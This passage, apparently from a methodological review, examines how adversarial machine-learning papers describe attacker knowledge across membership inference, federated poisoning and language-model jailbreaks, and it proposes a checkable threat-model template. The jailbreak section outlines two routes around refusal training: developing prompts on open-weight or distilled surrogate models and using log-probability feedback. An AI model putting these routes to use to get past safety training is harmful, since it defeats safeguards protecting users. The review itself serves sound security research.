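The last row describes an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data. Shokri and colleagues give this attack's accuracy as 90% in their introduction, but that figure is its precision. The attack missed almost half of the members, so its accuracy was 23 points lower than with real data, while its precision was only four points lower. It also used far more queries. Each artificial record took 156 on average, so generating 30,000 records took about 4.7 million. The researchers add that this way of generating records may not work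 for high-resolution images.

The attack's accuracy also depends on how much detail the target's answers give. Shokri and colleagues tested this on networks they had trained themselves. When the target returned only its top label, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66% on the purchase data and from 83% to 73% on hospital records. On the purchase data, the attack lost over 60% of its advantage over guessing, although they call it robust to such restrictions.

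### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, removed these assumptions step by step. They first replaced the ten shadow models with one, then stopped matching the target's settings and model type, and finally trained the shadow model on unrelated data. They report precision and recall, where guessing scores 0.5.

| What the attacker gave up | Target | Before | After |
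|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten shadow models | CIFAR-100 | 0.95 and 0.94 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| The target's settings (attacker used half the values) | Purchases | 0.89 and 0.86 | 0.86 and 0.83 |
| The target's settings (attacker used double the values) | Purchases | 0.89 and 0.86 | 0.82 and 0.80 |
| The type of model | Purchases, random forest | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.94 and 0.93 |
| Same-distribution data (shadow model trained on newsgroup posts) | CIFAR-100 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.94 and 0.93 |
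| Same-distribution data (shadow model trained on location records) | Purchases, Google's service | 0.90 and 0.89 | 0.80 and 0.78 |

A shadow model trained on text can help attack an image classifier because the attack model uses only the target's three highest scores. On these two data sets, the scores for training records formed similar patterns.

The last attacker has no shadow model and flags a record if the target's highest score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the attacker sends the target 1,000 random inputs and takes the level that only the top 10% reach. Salem and colleagues report that this attack did only slightly worse than the others on most of the data sets they tried, but badly on one version of the purchase data.

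They conclude that membership inference is a much more serious risk than earlier work suggested. The results support this for the models they tested, but the attacker kept some advantages. To attack a model of unknown type, the attacker trained three types of classifier, and the target's type was always among them. When the attacker guessed a single type, the results were "not very promising". For attacks that used unrelated data, the summary comparison shows the result from the best source data set for each target. Some pairs of data sets worked badly, and an attacker who doesn't know the target's members can't easily check which source is best.

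The targets were also unusually easy to attack. The CIFAR-100 network classified only 22% of new images correctly, 78 points below its accuracy on its training images. Such a gap is a sign of overfitting, where a network learns its training examples much better than the general task. Salem and colleagues then trained the network with dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random connections during training. The attack's precision and recall fell to 0.61 and 0.60, even though the attacker knew about the dropout and used it in the shadow model. Extra knowledge adds little when a target leaks so much about its training data, but it may matter more for a better-trained target.

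### The threshold and the reference data

Researchers now usually compare new attacks with LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack published in 2022, which *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls the primary benchmark. LiRA judges each record separately, because some records are harder to classify than others whether or not the model has seen them. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, then checks which group the target resembles. If p is a model's confidence in the record's correct label, the attacker computes φ = log(p / (1 − p)), whose values roughly follow a bell curve in each group. The attacker then compares the heights of the two curves at the target's value of φ:

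Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

N is the normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A large Λ suggests that the record was in the training set.

This attack is black-box in that it uses only the target's outputs, but *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) lists detailed knowledge of the target's architecture and hyperparameters among its assumptions. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) used 256 shadow models for LiRA and between 10 and 256 for competing methods, so the attacker also needs a lot of computing power.

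*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) examines a less visible assumption about how the attacker decides that Λ is large enough to infer membership. Most evaluations set this threshold using the target's scores on records whose membership the researchers already know, but an attacker with that information wouldn't need the attack. Those scores are part of the attacker's knowledge because the threshold affects whether a record is classified as a member.

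Jebreel and colleagues instead set the threshold with shadow models. They also trained the targets to overfit less, without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.001% among non-members. When they set the threshold on the target, there were no false alarms, so precision was 100%. When they set it with shadow models, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets.

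The effect on precision depends on how many of the candidate records are members. Suppose an attack flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, 91% of the flagged records are members. If only 1% of the candidates are members, 9% of the flagged records are. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, precision averaged 90.93% when one candidate in ten was a member and 66.52% when one in a hundred was. At one in ten, it fell to 70.75% for targets fine-tuned from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Changing the threshold made little difference for strongly overfitted targets.

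Even this experiment gives the attacker more knowledge than the threat model requires. Jebreel and colleagues describe an attacker who approximates the target's training settings, but they trained 256 networks with identical settings and used each one in turn as the target. They trained each network on half of the same data set, so any shadow model shared about half of the target's training records. Shokri and colleagues had kept the shadow and target training data separate. Jebreel and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on what a strong attacker could achieve, and the extra knowledge is consistent with that, but the results can't show how the attack performs when the attacker has the wrong data.

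Other evaluations suggest that attacks perform worse with mismatched data. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) used CINIC-10, which combines small photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker's shadow data came from the CIFAR-10 part and the target's training data from the ImageNet part. All the individual attacks did significantly worse than when the data matched. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) points out that earlier tests of mismatched data didn't cover an attacker who has no examples of some of the target's classes, as an outsider plausibly might not. These findings don't contradict Salem and colleagues' results, since the attacks and targets were different, but they make it unsafe to assume that any data will work.

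*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind the best black-box attacks: the attacker knows the training hyperparameters, the non-members come from the same distribution as the members, and the attacker knows what fraction of the candidates are members. It reports that the attacks perform significantly worse without these assumptions. The paper also promotes its own rival attack, which needs the target's weights and a pool of candidates that contains all or part of the training set. It calls this attack white-box, but the attacker doesn't know the hyperparameters that the "black-box" attacker knows, so neither attacker knows strictly less than the other. The paper adds that published tests of the older attacks also used a pool containing the whole training set, although those attacks don't require it in principle.

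A paper that labels a membership inference attack should therefore also state where the shadow data and the threshold came from. Some sources are easy to defend because an outsider can collect the data without the developer's help. For example, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that anything posted after a model's release can serve as known non-members.

### What a poisoner knows about other participants

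For poisoning attacks, "limited knowledge" can mean that the attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm, the parameters or some of the training data. In federated learning, the attacker's knowledge of other participants also matters, but schemes such as FAIL don't list it separately.

Federated learning lets many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. The clients may be phones or hospitals. In each round, a server sends the current model θ to some of the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update ∇, the resulting change in the parameters. The server combines the updates:

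θ_new = θ + η · agg(∇₁, …, ∇ₙ)

Here η is the step size and agg is the aggregation rule. The simplest rule averages the updates, while defensive rules discard or shrink updates that look unusual. Whether a harmful update looks unusual depends on what the honest clients send, so an attacker who can see those clients' updates has a clear advantage.

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) review the assumptions behind attacks that try to lower the shared model's accuracy. They define full knowledge as access to every client's data and partial knowledge as access only to the data of clients the attacker controls. They consider full knowledge impractical in real systems and test only partial knowledge. Their attacker computes honest updates from the controlled clients' data and uses these as a sample of what the other clients might send.

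The quality of that sample depends on how many clients the attacker controls. In one of their set-ups, 1,000 clients had about 50 CIFAR-10 images each, so an attacker with 10% of the clients would hold about 5,000 images and one with 0.1% would hold 50. Earlier papers had often assumed control of 20% or more, which gives the attacker a better picture of the honest updates and more clients to attack with. "Partial knowledge" can therefore describe very different attackers unless the paper also gives the share of clients.

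When attackers controlled a realistic share of clients (at most 0.1%), the attacks reduced the accuracy of defended systems by no more than about one percentage point. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this robustness mainly to the server choosing only a few clients per round, so many rounds include none of the attacker's. They didn't test an attacker with full knowledge, so their results don't show how much seeing the honest clients' updates would have helped the attacker.

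Their labels also need checking. They call one attacker "nobox", defined as not knowing the shared model's architecture, parameters or outputs. But this attacker knows the aggregation rule, which is the defence, and in some experiments also knows the architecture. The attack was weaker when the attacker guessed the architecture wrongly, so this knowledge mattered. As with Li and Bose's no-box attackers, readers can learn little from the name about what the attacker has. The numbering is also inconsistent. In the text, T4 is the attacker who poisons data without seeing the model, but in the table of threat models that attacker is T5, and T4 is one who sees the model and alters the updates directly. A later paper that says only "we assume T4" could mean either.

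*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) gives a practical reason to doubt attacks that require honest clients' current updates. The attacker would have to wait for the slowest of those clients before computing a harmful update, and might then miss the deadline for sending it. *XFED* (2026) studies attacker-controlled clients that don't communicate even with one another. It describes being unable to access other updates as a particular difficulty for such an attacker.

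Researchers also disagree about what the terms mean. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies systems in which clients add random noise to their reports to protect privacy. Its "global-knowledge" attacker knows the number of honest clients and intercepts their reports, its "partial-knowledge" attacker knows only the number, and its "local-knowledge" attacker has neither. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' work, partial knowledge instead means the data of the controlled clients. For any federated attack, a reader can check whose updates are used to compute the harmful update. If they include the honest clients' updates from the current round, the paper should explain how the attacker got them in time.

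### Black-box access to a language model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it would normally refuse. Papers on jailbreaks use the same three labels as papers on image classifiers, but a language model can give an attacker more kinds of feedback, and the attacker has more ways to get a model that resembles the target.

The feedback may include more than the text of the response. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. An attacker who receives these log-probabilities can see whether a change to the prompt made a certain response slightly more likely, even if the text stayed the same. The difference between receiving log-probabilities and receiving only text is similar to that between scores and labels from an image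 classifier.

*TASO* (2025) counts log-probabilities as part of black-box access and gives the example of an OpenAI interface that returned them for up to 20 tokens. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls attacks that use log-probabilities gray-box because it regards them as partial signals from inside the model. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) has no gray-box category and defines white-box access as "partial or full visibility" of the model's internals. The same attack could therefore be called black-box, gray-box or, if log-probabilities count as internals, white-box. The white-box label would be a stretch, because the third paper's examples of internals are parameters, gradients and activations.

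Black-box attackers also differ in how many attempts they get. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a black-box attacker who submits one prompt and sees one response. In *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), black-box attackers can revise their prompts repeatedly based on the responses. Only the second kind of attacker can learn from failed attempts, so success rates for the two aren't comparable.

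That paper also allows black-box attackers to use surrogate models, while *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) restricts them to changing prompts and observing outputs. When a surrogate is used, whether the black-box label is misleading depends on how closely the surrogate is related to the target. Suppose a company runs a private chat model and publishes the weights of a smaller model from the same family. An attacker could use full access to the smaller model to develop a prompt, then try it on the private one. The attacker never sees the private model's internals, but the two models may share an architecture, much of their training data and similar refusal training. An open model from an unrelated developer would have less in common with the target, but a table could list both attacks as "black-box transfer".

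The relationship may be even closer if the service fine-tuned its model from one whose weights anyone can download. The label "black-box (gradient access to the target's base model)" would make this clear.

A surrogate may also be distilled from the target, which means training it to imitate the target's outputs, much as Papernot and colleagues trained their image surrogates on a target's labels. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classes two relevant methods as black-box. In one, the attacker fine-tunes a surrogate on the target's responses. In the other, the attacker assumes that an open model behaves like the target. The first method requires queries before the attack, and a paper that counts only the final attempts leaves them out. An attacker who downloads a model that someone else distilled from the target may send no preliminary queries,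 but the attack still depends on the target's answers. A useful description therefore states, if known, who collected the responses and how many there were.

Papers also use the white-box label inconsistently. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* gives the white-box attacker the training data and the ability to fine-tune the target. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* gives the attacker the parameters, gradients and architecture but excludes both the training data and fine-tuning. The difference matters because an attacker who can fine-tune a model may be able to change its tendency to refuse without a clever prompt.

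The attacker's knowledge of the defence also needs checking, because a commercial service usually surrounds its model with filters and a system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions). *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence, specifies that the attacker can submit any text and observe the final outcome but can't see inside the model, the safety classifier or the defence. This is clearer than most statements, but it leaves open whether the attacker has read how the defence works. As with image defences, an attacker who has may get very different results from one who hasn't.

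The short MLCommons statement excludes access to the weights, training data, system prompt, safety classifiers and hidden settings, as well as attacks that adapt over several turns. A reader can therefore tell that a good score on the benchmark doesn't show that a model can resist an attacker who keeps revising the prompt. For this or any similar benchmark, readers still need to check whether the designers chose the prompts by trying them on the models they later tested.

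This is evidence that the labels conflict, but not that any particular kind of access made an attack more successful. To measure the effect of access, researchers would have to run the same attack on the same target with and without log-probabilities, or replace a related surrogate with an unrelated one while keeping the number of queries fixed.

### The three fields compared

The table lists the knowledge to look for in each field when a paper calls its attacker black-box, no-box or limited.

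| Field | Data | Defence | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Records like the target's training data, a pool that contains the training set, or the fraction of candidates that are members | The measures against overfitting that the attacker copies in the shadow models | Full confidence scores or only labels, and any target scores used to set the threshold |
| Poisoning in federated learning | The honest clients' data, or only the data of controlled clients | The server's aggregation rule and its limits | The honest clients' current updates, and the shared model in rounds that include a controlled client |
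| Language models | An open-weight relative of the target, or a model distilled from its outputs | The system prompt, filters and safety classifiers | One response or many, log-probabilities, and queries made to train a surrogate |

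## Write a threat-model statement that can be checked

A reader can check a threat-model statement if the paper's code or results could contradict it. "We propose a black-box attack" is too vague to check, because nearly any attack that doesn't use the target's parameters is black-box under some definition. A reader can check "The surrogate was trained on none of the target's training images" by looking up the surrogate's training data. Published guidelines already call for precision, but they give little help with the wording and differ on which attacker a paper should describe.

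### What the guidelines ask for

In their 2019 guidelines for papers on defences, Carlini and colleagues list the threat model among the items that can invalidate a whole evaluation if authors get them wrong. Authors should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and justify any limit on perturbation size. If they present the defence as a security measure, the threat model should also describe a realistic attacker.

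A defender may keep some information secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot work it out. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for every image meet both conditions. A fixed list of random numbers r that the system adds to the network's scores fails the second, because an attacker who can compute the network's own scores z(x) can send one image, receive z(x) + r, and subtract z(x) to find r.

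The guidelines are looser about the labels. Carlini and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as having no knowledge of the model but "varying degrees" of access, which can include access to the training data. They also advise anyone who tests a defence by transfer to start with a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. This is good advice for a defence paper because it makes the test harder. But a researcher who follows it and calls the result black-box has tested an attacker with the target's whole training set. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2017, before the guidelines appeared, but researchers can now cite the guidelines to support it.

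In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls, and more than half had an "inappropriate threat model", at least in part.

Arp and colleagues define the pitfall as a failure to consider attacks on the machine learning itself, such as poisoning and evasion. Most of the 30 papers use machine learning for a security task such as detecting malware, so the last figure shows that many designers of such systems ignored these attacks. It doesn't measure how often papers on adversarial machine learning mislabel what the attacker knows.

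Another of the ten pitfalls, biased parameter selection, covers settings that depend on the test data, which is the same mistake as tuning an attack on the target. The reviewers sometimes couldn't tell whether a paper had made this mistake, because its authors hadn't described how they chose their settings. Arp and colleagues recommend precise threat models, adaptive attackers and, where possible, white-box attacks. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still tells researchers to read the ten pitfalls before they design an experiment.

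In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) call for threat models that cover the whole system around a model and the cost of attacking it. They reviewed 1,549 papers published at the same four conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

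They also found that authors used the labels inconsistently, and their conference poster quotes five examples. Shan and colleagues give a white-box attacker the architecture and parameters but not the training data. Hui and colleagues use "gray-box" for nearly the same attacker, who knows almost everything about the model except the training data. Suya and colleagues give a black-box attacker pretrained models for the target's task, possibly trained on similar data, while Co and colleagues give a black-box attacker no access to surrogate data sets.

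### Worst-case or realistic attackers

In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner tested such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against that attacker. Carlini and colleagues regret that this wasn't made clear, and ask later authors not to cite the 2017 paper in support of that threat model. But Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

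Carlini and colleagues accept black-box threat models as long as the defence itself isn't secret, so the two positions conflict only over attackers who know nothing about the defence.

Apruzzese and colleagues support their position with three case studies. The first is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers and combines machine learning with other methods. The upper layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. The sender gets no immediate answer and may not know that a model has judged the message. A threat model in which the target returns a label for each query would misdescribe this system, even if it correctly described the network in the last layer.

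The second case is a commercial detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training set. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that attackers had known for decades.

The third is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted their solutions last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, so a query count alone would leave out much of the effort behind their attacks.

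Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the six most studied kinds of attack with survey answers from 271 practitioners. All the threat models applied to some real systems, but research was "often too generous with the attacker" and assumed access to information that is not often available in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, argues that outsiders have no access to a detector's gradients and that such systems aren't built to answer their queries. This argument also helps the paper's case for its own proposal, a lightweight alternative to the usual defences.

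The best argument for worst-case testing is that ordinary testing misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one random choice in a billion. A million random tests would find a failure with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

An attacker who searches deliberately may find a failure quickly. If a strong attacker doesn't find one, the system probably won't fail by accident. Testing against an attacker is therefore useful even for a system that nobody has a motive to attack.

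The evidence about real attackers is also weaker than the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. A phishing page doesn't show how its author designed it. Their cases date from 2021 and 2022, and attackers may have changed their methods since.

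Gradient-based tests can be informative about real attackers even if those attackers never compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients as running much the same search, but picking candidate changes at random and keeping the best. If that model is accurate, gradients mostly save the attacker effort, and attackers with and without them exploit the same weaknesses.

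The attacker a paper should describe depends on its claim. Carlini and colleagues expect a spam filter whose attackers can't access the model to be evaluated very differently from a self-driving car's vision system in the worst case. A defence paper that claims robustness needs to describe the worst-case attacker, while an attack paper that warns about deployed services needs to describe one who could exist outside the laboratory. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* proposes developing realistic benchmark threat models separately from "lab" ones. A single paper can make the same separation by reporting two results, each with its own threat-model statement.

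### Two papers that followed the 2019 guidelines

In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) propose a kind of adversarial training in which a second network learns to produce the adversarial examples. In an appendix, they go through Carlini and colleagues' checklist and say they have verified every item. Their entry under "State a precise threat model" is that the defence has no detector and no denoiser, doesn't hide its gradient, and has no awareness of the attack. The entry describes only the defence, not what the attacker knows, wants or can do.

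Some of the missing information is elsewhere in the paper. Jiang and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with access to all the parameters and a black-box attacker as one without that access. Their black-box surrogates have the target's architecture but a different random seed. They tried one ordinary surrogate and two trained with different forms of adversarial training. One version of their defence kept 86.87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against adversarial examples from the ordinary surrogate and 69.95% against those from the surrogate trained with PGD. Both results are black-box, but the second attacker had a reason to choose a defended surrogate, and the checklist entry doesn't cover the knowledge behind that choice.

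The checklist also has an item on accuracy for unaltered images, which they answered "We reported." They did report it, but the figure for what appears to be the same network is 85.31%, lower than its 86.87% under attack. An attack shouldn't make a classifier more accurate, so the two tables probably describe different networks or contain an error. The item covers only whether authors reported the figure, so they could answer it correctly without noticing the discrepancy.

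Sperl and Böttinger (2020), in *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks*, used the guidelines more successfully. Their defence changes the loss function to imitate the effects of adversarial training without producing adversarial examples. A separate threat-model section covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes the range from a black-box attacker, who sees only inputs and outputs, to a white-box attacker, who also sees the gradients, the weights and the outputs of the inner layers. Sperl and Böttinger assume a white-box attacker who knows about the modified training.

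They then exclude attacks designed to exploit the properties that their training changes, and leave these for future work. Their attacker therefore knows about the defence but makes no special use of this knowledge. This falls short of the guidelines, which treat adaptive attacks as essential. Stating the limit doesn't make the test any stronger, but it lets a reader see from one paragraph that the results cover standard attacks such as PGD and not an attack built for this defence.

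Two papers are too few to show how often authors follow the guidelines. The results from Tramèr and colleagues give a broader picture of one requirement, adaptive attacks. By 2020 authors had started to run them, possibly because reviewers demanded them, but they didn't always run them well. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) also blame a neglect of rigorous, standardized evaluation for the many defences that later tests found to be flawed, and warn that research on language models may repeat the pattern.

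Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn that following the list blindly will probably do harm. An item such as "state a precise threat model" is especially easy to tick because an author can write almost anything under it. It is harder to give a vague answer on a form that requires particular facts.

### A six-line template

The template below covers only the attacker's knowledge. A complete statement also needs a sentence on the attacker's goal and another on capabilities, including the perturbation budget and where the altered input enters the system.

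| Line | What the entry should cover | What authors easily leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture, parameters, input features and possible labels | The input size and the list of labels |
| Data | Source and amount of the attacker's data | The data behind a downloaded surrogate |
| Training | Loss function, training schedule, image preparation and starting weights | A script that produced both the surrogate and the target |
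| Defence | Whether there is one, its type and settings, and any randomness | A surrogate chosen because the target has a defence |
| Queries and feedback | Number of queries, what each answer contains and how soon it arrives | Repeated attempts on the same image |
| Tuning on the target | Every setting, surrogate or stopping point that depended on the target's answers | Trial runs before the main experiment |

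The first five lines combine the published inventories of attacker knowledge with Athalye and colleagues' list of what a developer might reveal. None of these sources has a separate line for tuning. Carlini and colleagues come closest by asking authors to report every attack setting and how they chose it.

Each item gets one of three marks:

- **Known:** the attacker has it from the start.
- **Obtainable:** the attacker starts without it but can get it, and the entry explains how and at what cost.
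- **Unknown:** the attacker never has it, so the attack has to work without it.

A line may need more than one mark. For instance, an attacker often knows the possible labels but not the parameters, and both belong under "model".

The marks should describe what the experiment used, whether or not the authors thought of it as knowledge. If one public script trained both the surrogate and the target, the attacker benefited from the target's training procedure, so marking that procedure "unknown" would be wrong. The correct mark is "obtainable" if an outsider could find the script and would have a reason to use it. Otherwise, the correct mark is "known".

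"Obtainable" is the easiest mark to misuse. Writing that "pretrained models are widely available" doesn't show how an attacker would get a suitable one for a particular target. A usable entry names the model and where to download it, gives the price of the queries, or estimates how many hours it would take to collect and label the images. An estimate of hours will be rough, but it accounts for work that none of the 88 papers in Apruzzese and colleagues' review measured.

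Listing an item as "unknown" to the attacker strengthens the claim in an attack paper, because the attack has to succeed without the item, but it makes the test in a defence paper easier, so the authors have to justify it. They can check the item against Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for a secret. If it fails either one, they should treat it as known in the main test.

### Rewriting "we propose a black-box attack"

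In this invented example, researchers write, "We propose a black-box attack on ImageNet classifiers." They downloaded a ResNet-50 that somebody else had trained on ImageNet to use as the surrogate. They altered 1,000 validation images by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels and tested them on five classifiers with other architectures, one of which was adversarially trained. All five were trained on the same ImageNet training set as the surrogate. The researchers tried five step sizes on all five targets and kept the one with the highest average success rate.

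An honest first attempt at the template would look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Architecture and parameters: unknown. The 1,000 labels and the input size: known |
| Data | Obtainable: a free ResNet-50 that learned from the targets' training images |
| Training | Obtainable: the download page links to a script, which also produced four of the five targets |
| Defence | Unknown: the surrogate and settings are the same for every target |
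| Queries and feedback | Unknown: no answers before the final attempt |
| Tuning on the target | Obtainable: the success or failure of 5,000 altered images on each target, used to choose the step size |

The last two lines contradict each other. Testing five step sizes on 1,000 images takes 5,000 answers from each target, or 25,000 in total, and an attacker who gets no answers before the final attempt couldn't collect them. The word "black-box" had made this contradiction hard to see. The authors can either count those answers as queries or choose the step size on other classifiers and rerun the main experiment. They choose the second option and add two classifiers used only for tuning.

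The input size reveals another assumption. The authors had passed finished images of 224 × 224 pixels directly to each network, which bypasses the resizing in a real service. They decide to save each altered image as a file and let every target apply its own preparation. Their claim now reads:

> We propose an untargeted transfer attack on ImageNet classifiers. The attacker does not know the target's architecture, parameters or defence and submits each altered image once. The attacker knows the 1,000 labels and has a public ResNet-50 trained on the same images as the target and, in most cases, with the same script. We chose all settings using two classifiers that are not targets. Each pixel changes by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and the target receives an ordinary image file.

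The paper can still use "black-box (same training images, no queries)" in its headings. The new wording requires several experiments, some of which the authors hadn't run.

| Wording | Experiment it requires | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the architecture | Targets from several families, with a separate result for each | A surrogate chosen to match each target |
| Does not know the defence | The same surrogate and settings against ordinary and defended targets, with separate results | Settings that change when the target is defended |
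| Submits each image once | One altered version of each image, counted as a success or a failure | Code that makes several versions and keeps one that works |
| In most cases with the same script | Separate results for targets from the same script and from other scripts | A single average over all targets |
| Settings chosen on other classifiers | A new run on all five targets with the settings fixed in advance | A change to the settings after the first result from a target |
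| An ordinary image file | Saving the file, reading it again and applying the target's own resizing | A perturbation added after resizing |

In the fourth row, the only target trained with a different script shouldn't also be the only defended target, because a lower success rate could then come from either the defence or the script. The experiment needs at least one more target, an undefended classifier trained with a different script.

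The phrase about the training images doesn't require an experiment, since it restricts the claim to targets trained on ImageNet. A broader claim would require testing a surrogate trained on other images. Authors should also compare their attack with older ones that use the same surrogate, budget and running time, and with random noise at the same budget.

The success rate will probably fall, because the old step size was chosen for working best on these targets and resizing may remove part of the perturbation. The new figure should replace the old one in both the abstract and the results, because many readers will see only the abstract.

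A defence paper can use the same six lines, but most of its entries should be "known". Jiang and colleagues could have filled in the "model" line from their own definitions: parameters known for the white-box tests, and only the architecture known for the black-box tests. The "defence" line would have needed two entries for the black-box tests, one for an attacker with an ordinary surrogate and one for an attacker with an adversarially trained surrogate.

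### Checking the statement against the code

Carlini and colleagues want authors to release their code and trained models, preferably with a single command that runs the complete defence on an input. Without that release, others may have to rebuild a defence before they can test it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as evaluating them. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only half had public code.

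A reader who has the code can check much of the template in a few minutes. The data-loading file shows which images the surrogate was trained on. A call to the target inside the attack loop means the attacker uses queries. Separate settings files for each target suggest that the attacker tuned the attack to each one or knew about the defence.

Tuning is the hardest line to verify, because authors rarely publish the trial runs that came before the final version. They can make verification easier by recording the settings, with a date, before running anything on the targets. Running the code can't establish whether an outsider could get an item marked "obtainable". An artifact review, in which conference volunteers run a paper's code, may reproduce every number with a surrogate that nobody outside the authors' company could have trained. A reviewer can check that an item is obtainable by following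 the route the authors describe, for example by trying to download the model without an account at their institution.
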